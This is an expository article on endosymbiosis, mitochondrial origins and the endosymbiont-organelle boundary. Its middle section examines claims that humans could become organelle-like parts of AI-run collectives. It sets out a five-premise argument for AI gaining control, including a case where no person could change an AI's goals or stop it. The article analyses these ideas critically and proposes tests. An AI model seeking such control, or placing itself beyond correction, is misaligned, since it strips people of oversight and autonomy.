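# Endosymbiosis and obligate mutualism as analogies for human-AI integration

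## Symbiosis, mutualism and the origin of mitochondria

Symbiosis is a close and lasting association between two different kinds of organism. A lichen, for instance, is a fungus living with an alga, and many sap-feeding insects carry bacteria in their cells that make nutrients the sap lacks. When one partner lives inside the other's body or cells, it is called an endosymbiont and the other is called the host. The best-known endosymbiont is a once free-living bacterium that evolved into the mitochondrion, the structure in human cells that uses oxygen to release energy from food.

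A symbiosis may benefit both partners or only one, and biologists distinguish these cases by comparing fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. In a mutualism, each partner has higher fitness with the other than without it, while in parasitism one partner gains and the other loses. Fitness matters because of natural selection, in which inherited traits become more common when organisms that have them leave more offspring than those that don't. As long as two partners reproduce separately, selection acts on them separately, so a bacterium that helps its host will spread only if the help leads to more bacteria of the same kind.

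Whether a symbiont helps or harms its host can depend on the environment. *Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria and also carries green algae, *Chlorella*, inside its cell. The algae supply sugar and oxygen, and the host supplies nitrogen compounds. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (Minter, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) compared the growth of host cells that kept their algae with that of cells cleared of them, using five strains at seven light levels. Light did not affect the growth of cleared cells. Cells with algae grew faster in brighter light, but in the dark their numbers stalled or fell. Cleared cells of two strains kept growing slowly in the dark, so the algae that benefit these hosts in the light are a burden to them in the dark.

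Whether the relationship is a mutualism in the light depends on whose fitness one counts. The glossary in *Endosymbiosis* considers only the host's fitness, which a parasite lowers and a mutualist raises. By that measure, the algae change from parasites to mutualists as the light increases. But in earlier work on one strain, Minter and colleagues had found that the algae gained nothing from living inside the host, and lost more as the light increased. Under the stricter definition, which requires both partners to gain, a brightly lit *Paramecium* of that strain is exploiting its algae, so a benefit to the host is poor evidence of a benefit to the symbiont.

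### Which partner depends on which

A partner in a symbiosis is obligate if it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and facultative if it can. The terms apply to one partner at a time, and Nguyen, van Baalen and colleagues (2020) stress in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* that one has to say which partner is meant. Many parasites, for example, need a host that would do better without them. Since each partner can be either obligate or facultative, there are four possible combinations, and Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) give examples of all four in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*.

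| Who is obligate | Example | How the partners live |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Legumes and rhizobia, soil bacteria that supply them with nitrogen | They join up in some environments and live apart in others |
| Host only | The giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* and the bacteria that feed it | Each generation of worms must pick up bacteria from the surroundings, where the bacteria can live alone |
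| Symbiont only | Aphids and *Regiella insecticola*, a bacterium that protects them from enemies | The bacterium lives only in insects; aphids without it suffer no appreciable loss |
| Both | Cicadas and the bacteria that make nutrients for them | Neither survives without the other |

A single pair of species can fall into several rows. In two of the five *Paramecium* strains both partners could live alone, in two more only the alga could, and in the last neither could. The strains whose partners could both live alone also grew best together, so greater dependence did not mean a better partnership. With five strains, this is only suggestive. Two of the dependent strains had also spent far longer in laboratory culture than the independent ones, and may have become dependent there.

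Hosts also vary in how much they depend on their symbionts. Fisher and colleagues measured this dependence as the drop in a host's fitness after experimenters removed its bacteria, and collected results for 106 symbioses across 89 host species. Fitness fell by an average of 43% when hosts lost bacteria that provide nutrients, and by 28% when they lost bacteria that provide defence. The figure for defence is less reliable because a defender's value depends on which enemies the experiment includes. Hosts depended more on bacteria that could not live without a host, which suggests that host and symbiont dependence tend to evolve together. Among the 54 symbioses with an estimated date of origin, older ones did not show significantly greater host dependence.

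It is puzzling that a symbiont should ever become obligate, because a facultative one has the best of both worlds. Nguyen and colleagues examined the puzzle with a model of a symbiont that is sometimes free and sometimes in a host. While free, it reproduces at rate ρ, dies at rate μ and enters hosts at rate βH, where H is the density of unoccupied hosts. Inside a host it releases free-living offspring at rate τ, multiplies along with the host at rate σ and dies at rate ν. One free individual then leaves, on average, this many free offspring:

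R₀ = [ρ + βHτ/(ν − σ)] / (βH + μ)

A new variant spreads if its R₀ is above one. The ρ term counts offspring produced alone, the term with τ counts those produced by way of a host, and dividing by βH + μ accounts for the length of the free stage. If the rates can vary independently, a variant that raises both ρ and τ always outcompetes the others, and no symbiont becomes dependent on its host. ρ can fall to zero only if there is a trade-off, such as spending energy on finding hosts instead of on reproducing, and if living inside the host is beneficial enough. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that facultative symbiosis should be the rule. However, their model holds the host's traits fixed, so it leaves out how the host's own evolution might make a symbiont dependent.

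### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

Human cells and their mitochondria depend on each other completely, yet both descend from cells that lived independently. Those ancestors were prokaryotes, small cells without a nucleus that are classed as either bacteria or archaea. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes, whose larger cells have a nucleus and, nearly always, mitochondria.

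From 1967 the American biologist Lynn Margulis argued that eukaryotes arose through a series of endosymbioses. According to *Bacteria–organelle communication in physiology and disease*, Margulis proposed that an oxygen-using bacterium moved into a host that could not use oxygen, and gave the host energy and protection from oxygen's toxic effects. Mitochondria resemble bacteria in that they have a double membrane, circular DNA and their own ribosomes (the machines that build proteins), and replicate independently. Margulis also argued that the whip-like flagella of eukaryotic cells came from another group of bacteria, the spirochaetes, a claim biologists have not accepted. *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* notes that Margulis kept this claim in later versions of the theory.

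Resemblance alone left room for doubt, and the theory was controversial until gene sequences settled the question. Mitochondria carry their own genes for the RNA in their ribosomes, so researchers could place them on the same family tree as free-living cells. If mitochondria had formed from the cell's own material, those genes should most resemble the ones in the nucleus. They were bacterial instead, and the slowly changing versions in plants pointed to one class, the alphaproteobacteria, as *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* recounts. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, call the bacterial origin "indisputable".

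The host is harder to identify. In 2015 researchers reading DNA from deep-sea sediment found the first of the Asgard archaea. Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira (2026), in *Asgard archaea*, describe them as the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes, with hundreds of genes that biologists had previously seen only in eukaryotes. Tobiasson and colleagues traced the ancestry of 4,290 well-resolved groups of eukaryotic proteins, and Asgard archaea accounted for half of the total statistical weight. Alphaproteobacteria accounted for a much smaller share, mostly in proteins involved in respiration.

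Membranes pose a problem for the idea that the host was an Asgard archaeon. Archaea and bacteria build their membranes from different lipids, and eukaryotes have the bacterial kind, so an archaeal host must at some point have switched. Experimenters have engineered living bacteria with mixed membranes, usually with reduced fitness, which makes a gradual switch conceivable. Some biologists avoid the problem by supposing that an Asgard archaeon first moved into a different bacterium, which later took in the ancestor of the mitochondrion. *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, from June 2026, reports waves of genes from several other bacterial groups, but biologists cannot determine from such data which cell lived inside which.

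Biologists still disagree about how the bacterium got inside its host. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a 2017 critical review, compares eight scenarios. In one kind of scenario, the host was a predator that swallowed the bacterium by phagocytosis, the process some cells use to surround and digest food, but failed to digest it. In another, the two already lived on each other's waste products, a relationship called syntrophy, and over time one enclosed the other. In the hydrogen hypothesis, an example of this second kind, the host needed hydrogen that the bacterium gave off.

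In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) examined how complex the host cell was when it acquired the mitochondrion. They dated gene duplications that occurred before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, using the sequence differences that had built up since and fossils to calibrate the rate. They estimated that the partnership was probably under way about 2.2 billion years ago. About 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin were older than that, including duplications in genes for an internal skeleton, internal membranes and parts of the machinery of the nucleus. If these dates are right, the mitochondrion arrived late, in a cell that was already complex. It is unclear from the dates whether the host could swallow prey before it acquired the bacterium, because the cell's digestive compartments seem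 to have developed at about the same time.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, thinks the dates may be badly wrong. A bacterium using oxygen inside a host unused to it would have released reactive by-products that damaged the host's DNA. The resulting burst of mutation and repair would look, in today's genes, like a very long stretch of ordinary evolution. Speijer also asks why no descendants have been found of the complex cells that never acquired a mitochondrion. The Asgard archaea grown in laboratories so far have no visible internal organelles, and they live in partnership with other microbes, as the trading account predicts.

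Speijer concedes that most of the field disagrees. Tobiasson and colleagues found evidence for each side. The breadth of the Asgard contribution fits a host that was complex before the merger. But genes for respiration, which presumably all arrived with the bacterium, differ more than a hundredfold in how much they appear to have changed before the last common ancestor, so the amount of change in a gene is a poor guide to when it arrived. Kay and colleagues used a more flexible method than a simple count of changes, but acknowledge that rates probably varied in more complex ways than any current method captures. A late merger is currently better supported. Speijer says that an Asgard archaeon with a nucleus and the ability to engulf other cells would settle the matter.

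### What is left of the bacterium

The human mitochondrial genome is tiny. *Sequence and organization of the human mitochondrial genome* (Anderson et al., 1981) reports its complete sequence of 16,569 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. BioNumbers' *Number of base pairs in human mitochondrial genome* puts the number of genes at 37. Only 13 of these code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help build proteins.

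A working mitochondrion needs far more than the 13 proteins it makes itself. *MitoCarta3.0* (Rath, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) lists 1,136 human genes whose products work there, and about 99% of them are in the nucleus. The cell makes the proteins from these nuclear genes outside the mitochondrion and imports them, which many biologists consider the defining feature of an organelle. The 13 proteins made inside all belong to the mitochondrion's most important machinery, the respiratory chain, which extracts energy with the help of oxygen. The nucleus encodes the rest of that chain and nearly all the other proteins the mitochondrion needs.

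Mitochondrial DNA in other species has also lost most of its genes. The most gene-rich mitochondrial DNA yet found has 66 protein-coding genes, while a typical bacterium has thousands, according to Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*. Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus, and others disappeared through chance and selection once the cell no longer needed them.

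Many of the thousand or so nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins came from the host or appeared later, so they are not bacterial genes that moved to the nucleus. Chen and colleagues compared human mitochondria with those of seven other species, including yeast and relatives of the malaria parasite. For 192 of 852 human protein families, they found no counterpart in any of the other species' mitochondria. Hosts have kept modifying the organelle since they acquired it, and at least one, the free-living single-celled eukaryote *Monocercomonoides exilis*, seems to have lost it entirely.

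### When two organisms become one

The merger that produced the eukaryotic cell is a standard example of a transition in individuality, an evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) also emphasize reproduction, describing the process as joining a new reproducing collective while losing the capacity to reproduce independently.

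Dependence alone is therefore not enough to make two organisms a single individual. The *Riftia* tubeworm would die without its bacteria, but worm and bacteria reproduce separately and have to find each other again in every generation, so they remain two kinds of individual living together. A mitochondrion, by contrast, can leave descendants only inside the descendants of its cell. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adds that conflict among the parts must be "attenuated", which is a much weaker condition than having no conflict at all.

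The biologist David Queller called transitions egalitarian when unrelated partners merge and contribute different abilities, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. In fraternal transitions, relatives such as the cells of an animal's body group together and gain mainly from what *Evolutionary Connectionism* calls economies of scale.

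## The claim that humans could become parts of AI-run collectives

Several writers have suggested that people and machines could merge much as the archaeon and the bacterium did, with people in the bacterium's place. The result would be an AI-run collective, an organisation or society of people and machines in which AI handles coordination and makes the main decisions. People would keep the collective running, as mitochondria keep a cell running, and could no longer live outside it. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Some versions involve only dependence and others domination, while in the most recent version a new unit of natural selection would emerge.

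### Livestock, partners and organelles

In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a New Zealand newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and said their usefulness to people shaped them as natural selection shapes animals. His example of a vestigial organ was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which in older pipes had been a broad, flat foot for resting the hot bowl on a table.

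Butler expected machines to surpass people, who would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man" and would probably live better than before. Machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. This is a weak guarantee, since farmers depend on sheep and still eat them, and Butler had to add that machines could not eat people. The guarantee would also be temporary, because machines would need people for their survival as a species only until they could reproduce by themselves, and machinery was already helping to make machinery.

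Butler ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he wrote, people were already enslaved. Much of this is satire, but it contains a usable test of dependence, which is whether people could still give up the machines if they chose to.

Butler later worked the idea into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines for fear of them. A scholar in that country wonders whether people might become parasites on machines, like an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The scholar also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help, pointing out that red clover needs bumblebees to pollinate it, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Another scholar replies that machines are only extra limbs kept outside the body. On that view, a spade makes its user better equipped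 but is not a separate party that the user depends on.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider opened *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae can feed only inside the tree's ovary, so the relationship is obligate for both. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together about as closely, with the computer as a separate partner. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

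In Licklider's account, computers would take over such preparation, run models and test hypotheses against data. People would set the goals ("at least in the early years"), propose the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations for which the computer had no routine.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from older systems in which a machine extends a person's arm or eye, which is how Butler's second scholar saw all machines. He also distinguished it from "humanly extended machines", in which people do only the jobs that engineers could not automate. He considered these failed attempts at full automation and denied that they were symbiotic. By his standard, a collective in which people only fill the gaps in an AI's abilities would not be a symbiosis, even if each side needed the other.

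Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines alone would do most thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that by 1980 machines would be able to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves. That left perhaps fifteen years of symbiosis, though Licklider allowed that it might be "10 or 500". Figs and their wasps have been partners for tens of millions of years because each needs the other to reproduce, and nothing in Licklider's proposal gives people and computers that kind of tie.

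The microbiologist and novelist Joan Slonczewski used a closer union as the model, suggesting in *Mitochondrial Singularity* (2013) that we may be "becoming the mitochondria of our machines". Just as the mitochondrion's ancestor lost genes to the nucleus, people have handed over abilities to clothes, writing, printing and computers, and most can no longer remember a phone number long enough to dial it. Whenever a computer can do a new task, people decide that the task was never truly human, so the list of human contributions keeps shrinking. Slonczewski also worried that losing one ability could weaken others, because imagination draws on memory.

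Handing a skill over to AI is less like losing a gene than it seems, because a mitochondrion that has lost a gene cannot pass it on, whereas children can learn long division even if their parents have forgotten it. The two are alike only if the teaching, records and practice of the skill also disappear. Describing the mitochondrion as a bacterium that handed its work to the host also leaves out how much of the organelle came from the host.

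Slonczewski thought that machines had so far extended people more than replaced them, and asked what essential contribution humans would still make. Two possible answers came from science fiction stories in which humans are built into machines. In Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, a human brain controls a spaceship, while in *The Matrix* machines use people as a source of energy.

### A new unit of selection

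Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that natural selection could act on people and AI together. This could happen if, for example, children inherited AI devices carrying what their parents' devices had learned. In a 2025 opinion piece, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, proposed that AI could become the "informational center" of a new individual, coordinating human behaviour, memory and decisions. Humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies.

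Rainey and Hochberg start from a worldwide AI system that does not reproduce. They suggest that it could emerge through economic and other competition as well as by design, because organisations would favour AI that lasts, fits in and coordinates people well. People would shape the system, which would increasingly shape them and probably also modify its own code. Over time, selection could come to act on people and the system as a whole. Deric Bownds, a biologist who reprinted the opening of the paper on a blog, takes this to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

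The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see today. AI influences whom people choose as partners, which careers they enter and what education they can get. People train AI, and AI changes how people behave. As people rely on AI for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to manage without it. These signs point to influence and growing reliance, but none yet shows a human and an AI reproducing together, or selection favouring one such pair over another.

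Rainey and Hochberg point out a flaw in their own analogy. The eukaryotic cell came from two lineages that had each reproduced independently, whereas people made AI. In that respect AI is more like agriculture or language, which people also created and which then changed human evolution. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion gave up an independent life, but today's AI has no such life to give up, so people would be the ones to lose independence in a merger with AI.

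### Why a merger might be welcome

Rainey and Hochberg call a loss of human control "neither anomalous nor necessarily undesirable", because earlier transitions also took autonomy from the parts and produced "more stable, complex, and integrated forms of life". But according to the Max Planck Institute, they warn that AI that evolved by natural selection could become uncontrollable, and expect the outcome to depend more on governments and institutions than on technology. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they find it hard to predict whether the change would be adaptive, and want people to steer it to preserve human agency.

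Past mergers offer limited reassurance. The stability that Rainey and Hochberg describe is a property of the new individual, and a stable cell can contain parts that have lost nearly everything they once had. The record of past mergers is also biased towards success, because partnerships that collapsed left no descendants for biologists to study. Whether a merger is desirable for people depends on how their lives would go inside it, and evolutionary success does not measure that.

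Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who founded its Paradigms of Intelligence research team, is more optimistic. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) relies on symbiogenesis, the origin of new kinds of organism through the merger of existing ones. It takes three features of major evolutionary transitions from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry: entities that once replicated independently come to replicate only as parts of a whole, they divide labour among themselves, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

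Agüera y Arcas finds the same three features in a computer simulation. *AI Is Evolving* (Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, 2025) explains how it works. The simulation begins with a "soup" of random 64-byte strings. Eight of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them, runs the result as a program, splits it again and returns the halves to the soup. At first, little happens beyond an occasional changed byte. After a few million interactions, strings appear that copy themselves, although nobody wrote a program for copying.

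The simulation is good evidence that replicating programs can arise from random ones through repeated interaction. It is weaker evidence about people and AI, because all its strings use the same code and can overwrite one another, so a successful combination spreads by being copied into other strings. Agüera y Arcas sees a smaller gap between the two cases than most people would. The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that brains are literally computers. But even if he is right, people and AI still reproduce in different ways, and something would have to join those processes for them to replicate only as a whole.

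At the book's launch, in a conversation with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, Agüera y Arcas agreed that a long-term symbiosis of human and machine intelligence would be the next major transition. When Bratton asked for a criterion, Agüera y Arcas suggested the size of the change on a planetary scale. This criterion is much looser than the first feature on the book's list. The Industrial Revolution, his example of a big change, transformed the planet without making people and steam engines replicate as a unit.

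Agüera y Arcas rejects the idea that AI will replace people, arguing that "everything persists". When eukaryotes appeared, bacteria survived and gained new places to live, such as animal guts. He dismisses the fear of replacement as "dominance-hierarchy thinking", which he says wrongly applies the logic of two monkeys fighting over a mate to relations between species. He admits that some symbioses are aggressive and that the history of life includes die-offs and collapses.

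His examples are stronger evidence against replacement than against subordination. Most bacteria that flourish today descend from bacteria that never entered another cell. The lineage that became the mitochondrion also persists, but in a condition few people would choose. Communities that stayed out of an AI-run collective might be like the free-living bacteria, but if everyone joined, there would be no free-living humans left.

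### The argument in five premises

These texts contain an argument that none of them sets out in full. It has five premises:

1. People and AI come to need each other.
2. The need becomes hard to undo.
3. Their success becomes tied together, so that selection acts on the human-AI composite, meaning a person or group together with the AI systems coupled to them.
4. Control of the composite gathers in one partner.
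5. That partner is the AI.

The best evidence that one partner needs the other comes from separating them. Researchers could withdraw AI from workers, patients or whole organisations and record what gets worse, as biologists do when they remove a host's bacteria. They would also need to know how the same people did before they had AI, because people can come to rely on a tool that never improved their lives. For the dependence to be mutual, AI must also need people, so researchers would have to measure how much human work still goes into making chips, generating power, repairing equipment and training models. Butler's caveat applies here, since AI will need people less if machines take over that work. Rainey's 2023 paper treats AI as fully dependent on people from the start, and people as not yet fully dependent on AI.

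To judge whether dependence on AI is hard to reverse, one could measure how long people take to recover a skill after they stop using AI, and check whether anyone can still teach it. For a hospital or a bank, one could check whether it still has the staff, records and equipment for its old methods. Competition can also make dependence hard to reverse, because a firm that gave up AI might lose its customers to rivals even if every employee remembered how to do the work by hand.

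The Max Planck Institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that selection could act on human-AI systems as wholes only if they varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation. Shared benefits would not be enough. Evidence would have to show that some pairings leave more descendants than others and that the descendants resemble the pairings they came from. Rapid adoption of an AI system does not show this, because unrelated people can adopt the same system and drop it a year later. One society's victory over another does not show it either. Rainey compares such a victory to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, where neither population produced offspring populations in the way a beehive does. Even a composite that met these conditions might not be a single mind, which Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) treats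 as a separate question.

The best evidence about which partner has control comes from cases where their interests or decisions conflict. The signs of control are getting its way and being able to cut off the other's supplies, limit its reproduction or replace it. Influence is easier to observe than control and easily mistaken for it. For example, a driver who follows a navigation system all day is influenced by it but can ignore it at any junction.

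If control has become concentrated, the next question is whether AI holds it. Software that assigns shifts and dismisses workers may appear to be in charge even though a manager sets its targets and can change them at will. It would be evidence of AI control if no person or group could change the AI's goals or stop it, even if they kept the formal right to do so. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that having created AI would not protect people from ending up like mitochondria.

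The premises need not come true in this order, and none of them guarantees the next. In Rainey's example of inherited devices, society first ties the fates of people and AI together by law, and selection then makes people more dependent.

| What may be true | What may still be false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners rely on each other | The reliance is hard to undo | Legumes and rhizobia trade nutrients in some environments and live apart in others |
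| The reliance is hard to undo | Selection acts on the pair as a unit | *Riftia* tubeworms die without their bacteria, but each generation picks up new ones |
| Selection acts on the whole | One part controls it | Genes on a chromosome are passed on together, though no single gene runs the cell |
| One partner is in control | That partner is the AI | A firm's owners direct staff through AI and can rewrite its instructions |

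AI could also gain control without selection acting on human-AI composites. In that case people would not become organelles in the biological sense, but they could still become dependent members of an AI-run collective. People decide where horses live, what they do and which of them breed, even though the two species have never merged into a unit that reproduces as a whole. Butler's domesticated humans would be in the same position as the horses. A company or a state could likewise hand its main decisions to AI and leave its members no practical way out, even if it never produced anything biologists would call offspring.

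## Where an endosymbiont ends and an organelle begins

The idea that people could become organelles of an AI-run collective assumes a distinction between organelles and endosymbionts, and biologists have disagreed for forty years about how to draw it. Microscopists first used *organelle* for any small organ of a cell. Biologists kept the name for mitochondria and plastids (the group that includes chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants) even after accepting that both had once been bacteria. Researchers have since found many other bacteria living inside cells, integrated with their hosts to varying degrees, and it is unclear which of them should also be called organelles.

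### Four proposed criteria

Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, traces the most widely accepted criterion to Thomas Cavalier-Smith and J. J. Lee. In 1985 they argued that an endosymbiont has become an organelle once some of its genes have moved to the host's nucleus and the host sends back the proteins made from them. Mitochondria fit this description well, but gene transfer and protein import can occur separately. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in insect guts, has a nuclear gene that apparently came from its bacterial endosymbiont, yet the resulting enzyme works elsewhere in the cell. Hosts also send endosymbionts many proteins whose genes never belonged to the endosymbiont.

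Because of such cases, the microbiologist Eva Nowack proposed in 2014 that an endosymbiont becomes an organelle when it has lost so many genes that it cannot survive and multiply without importing proteins made from the host's genes. Where those host genes originally came from does not matter under this definition, but the endosymbiont must also benefit the host and pass from parent to offspring.

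Keeling and Archibald (2008), in *Organelle evolution*, also considered whether the two partners divide in step, which lets each daughter cell reliably receive its share of the endosymbiont. Another factor was how far the partners' chemistry had become complementary. They treated all of this as a matter of degree and predicted that no line between endosymbionts and organelles would ever be completely unambiguous.

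Gruber's own criterion is the loss of a separate lineage. A single coral can house several strains of algae, and one strain can live in several species of coral, so the algae and the corals have separate evolutionary histories and either can split into new species alone. Mitochondria lack this independence. When two partners always reproduce, exchange genes and form new species together, Gruber would count them as one species and call the absorbed partner an organelle. Gruber admits this criterion is harder to test than protein import, because failing to find an independent lineage does not prove there is none.

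### How a protein gets into a mitochondrion

A protein made outside a mitochondrion has to cross two membranes to reach the interior. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, outline the main route:

1. Ribosomes in the host's cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, build the protein from a copy of a nuclear gene. The protein begins with an extra stretch of amino acids, called a transit peptide, that works as an address label.
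2. Helper proteins bind to the new protein and bring it to the mitochondrion.
3. Receptors on the outer membrane recognise the label and pass the protein into a channel. The receptors and the channel are parts of one large assembly, the TOM complex.
4. A second assembly, TIM23, moves the protein through the inner membrane or inserts it there.

The protein crosses unfolded, and the voltage across the inner membrane helps pull it in. An enzyme inside usually cuts off the label, and the protein then folds into its working shape. Some proteins have their label in the middle of the chain and take other routes.

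Free-living bacteria have no comparable machinery for importing proteins. They can move proteins out of the cell, but the machinery that does this cannot simply run in reverse. The import machinery of mitochondria combines parts of bacterial and eukaryotic origin, and biologists have not been able to trace some of its central channels to any bacterial ancestor. Sørensen and colleagues think the difficulty of evolving such machinery was probably a main obstacle to the origin of organelles.

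Protein import gives the host control because the host's genes determine which proteins arrive and in what quantity. A mitochondrion with a mutation that favors faster DNA copying, for example, would still need copying enzymes encoded by nuclear genes. Supplying nutrients also gives a host some influence, but nutrients only feed processes that the endosymbiont's own genes direct, whereas imported proteins can direct those processes.

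The host may have controlled the bacterium before the bacterium depended on it. In the scenario that Sørensen and colleagues find plausible, though they stress that the data are limited, a host first sends in proteins that alter the bacterium's behaviour. Eventually it sends one that does the same job as one of the bacterium's own proteins. The bacterium's gene for that protein can then decay without immediate harm, after which the bacterium depends on the host's version. Once a general import system exists, hundreds of other proteins can enter through it.

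Importing proteins from its host does not by itself make an endosymbiont an organelle, however. Some legumes send hundreds of different small proteins into the rhizobia in their roots, but rhizobia still live independently in the soil, and the plant's proteins have not replaced any of their essential genes.

### Four hard cases

*Paulinella chromatophora* is an amoeba that lives by photosynthesis. Its two green bodies, called chromatophores, descend from a cyanobacterium that its ancestors acquired about 90 to 140 million years ago, long after plastids originated. When the amoeba divides, each daughter cell gets one chromatophore. In 2006, Theissen and Martin, in *The difference between organelles and endosymbionts*, and Debashish Bhattacharya and John Archibald, in a reply, disagreed about whether the chromatophore was an organelle or an endosymbiont. Counting lost genes could not settle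 the question. *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle* points out that the chromatophore had lost about as much of its genome as *Buchnera*, a bacterium in aphids that biologists did not call an organelle.

Experiments then showed that the chromatophore imports proteins from its host. Researchers gave the amoebae radioactive amino acids while blocking either the bacterial type of ribosome or the host's type, and found that the host's ribosomes made two small proteins that end up in the chromatophore's photosynthetic machinery. Later surveys found hundreds of imported proteins, most of them encoded by the host's own genes rather than by genes that had moved from the bacterium to the nucleus. They include enzymes that copy and repair the chromatophore's DNA and others that probably regulate its genes. The proteins appear to travel through the system the cell normally uses for secretion, which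 is a different route from the one into mitochondria, so hosts have evolved protein import more than once.

UCYN-A, a cyanobacterium inside the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, is the most recent candidate for organelle status. It converts nitrogen gas from the air into a form the alga can use, and the two have evolved together for about 91 million years. Tyler Coale and colleagues argued in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) that it has become an early-stage organelle, which they named the nitroplast. X-ray images showed that the alga's organelles line up and divide in a set order when the cell divides, and that UCYN-A divides as part of this sequence. According to Buehler, writing in *Science News*, about half the proteins inside UCYN-A come from the alga's genes. Researchers have found over 350 kinds of these proteins there, and 62% of them carry a shared extra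 segment that probably directs them to UCYN-A. But no one has found a gene that moved from UCYN-A to the alga's nucleus, so UCYN-A would not meet the full 1985 definition of an organelle.

Biologists have mostly accepted, with some reservations, the claim that UCYN-A is an organelle. A review from April 2026, *Living together*, treats it as one, whereas *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis*, from November 2025, calls it "organelle-like". The evidence comes from one cultured type, UCYN-A2, and may not hold for the other common type, UCYN-A1. *Comparative Genomics Insights Into the Evolutionary Disparities* (2025) found that their DNA sequences are less than 85% identical. The alga can also lose UCYN-A and survive in cultures supplied with nitrogen compounds. That counts against UCYN-A under Gruber's criterion, which requires each partner to be obligate, but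 not under Nowack's, which requires only that the endosymbiont depend on imported proteins.

Diatoms of the genus *Epithemia*, single-celled algae with glassy shells, contain nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria closely related to UCYN-A. The diatoms' ancestors acquired these cyanobacteria, called diazoplasts, between 12 and 35 million years ago, and diatoms pass them on through both sexual and asexual reproduction. *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) describes diazoplasts as permanent compartments of the cell. However, researchers have found only six host proteins concentrated in them, and it is unclear whether even those cross the bacterial membranes. A stable union can apparently last millions of years without much protein import.

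In *Angomonas deanei*, the host controls its endosymbiont's division, although the endosymbiont still makes nearly all of its own proteins. The partnership is 40 to 120 million years old. Each cell has exactly one endosymbiont, which divides just before its host does. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, published in March 2026, assigned 430 proteins to the endosymbiont or its surface. Only 11 came from the host's nuclear genes, and several of those assignments are provisional.

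At least two of the host's proteins help the endosymbiont divide. The bacterium has lost most of its own division genes but can still form a ring on the inside of its membrane where it is about to split. Jorge Morales and colleagues showed in 2023 that a host protein, ETP9, forms a second ring around the outside, much as related proteins do when mitochondria divide. In 2025, Maurya, Cadena and colleagues disabled the gene for another host protein, ETP2 (*Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*). Of 425 mutant cells, 32% contained long, undivided endosymbionts, 20% had lost their endosymbiont, and 45% looked normal. Only one mutant line grew, so they also blocked ETP2 production by a different method and saw the same long endosymbionts. They also found that the outer ring did not form without ETP2.

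Host cells with undivided endosymbionts were misshapen and often had several flagella but only one enlarged nucleus. A few pairs of daughter cells remained joined by a single endosymbiont that had not split. Disabling the gene in a strain without endosymbionts did not visibly change the cells. Controlling a partner's reproduction can thus make the controller vulnerable, because the host's own division now goes wrong when the endosymbiont's does.

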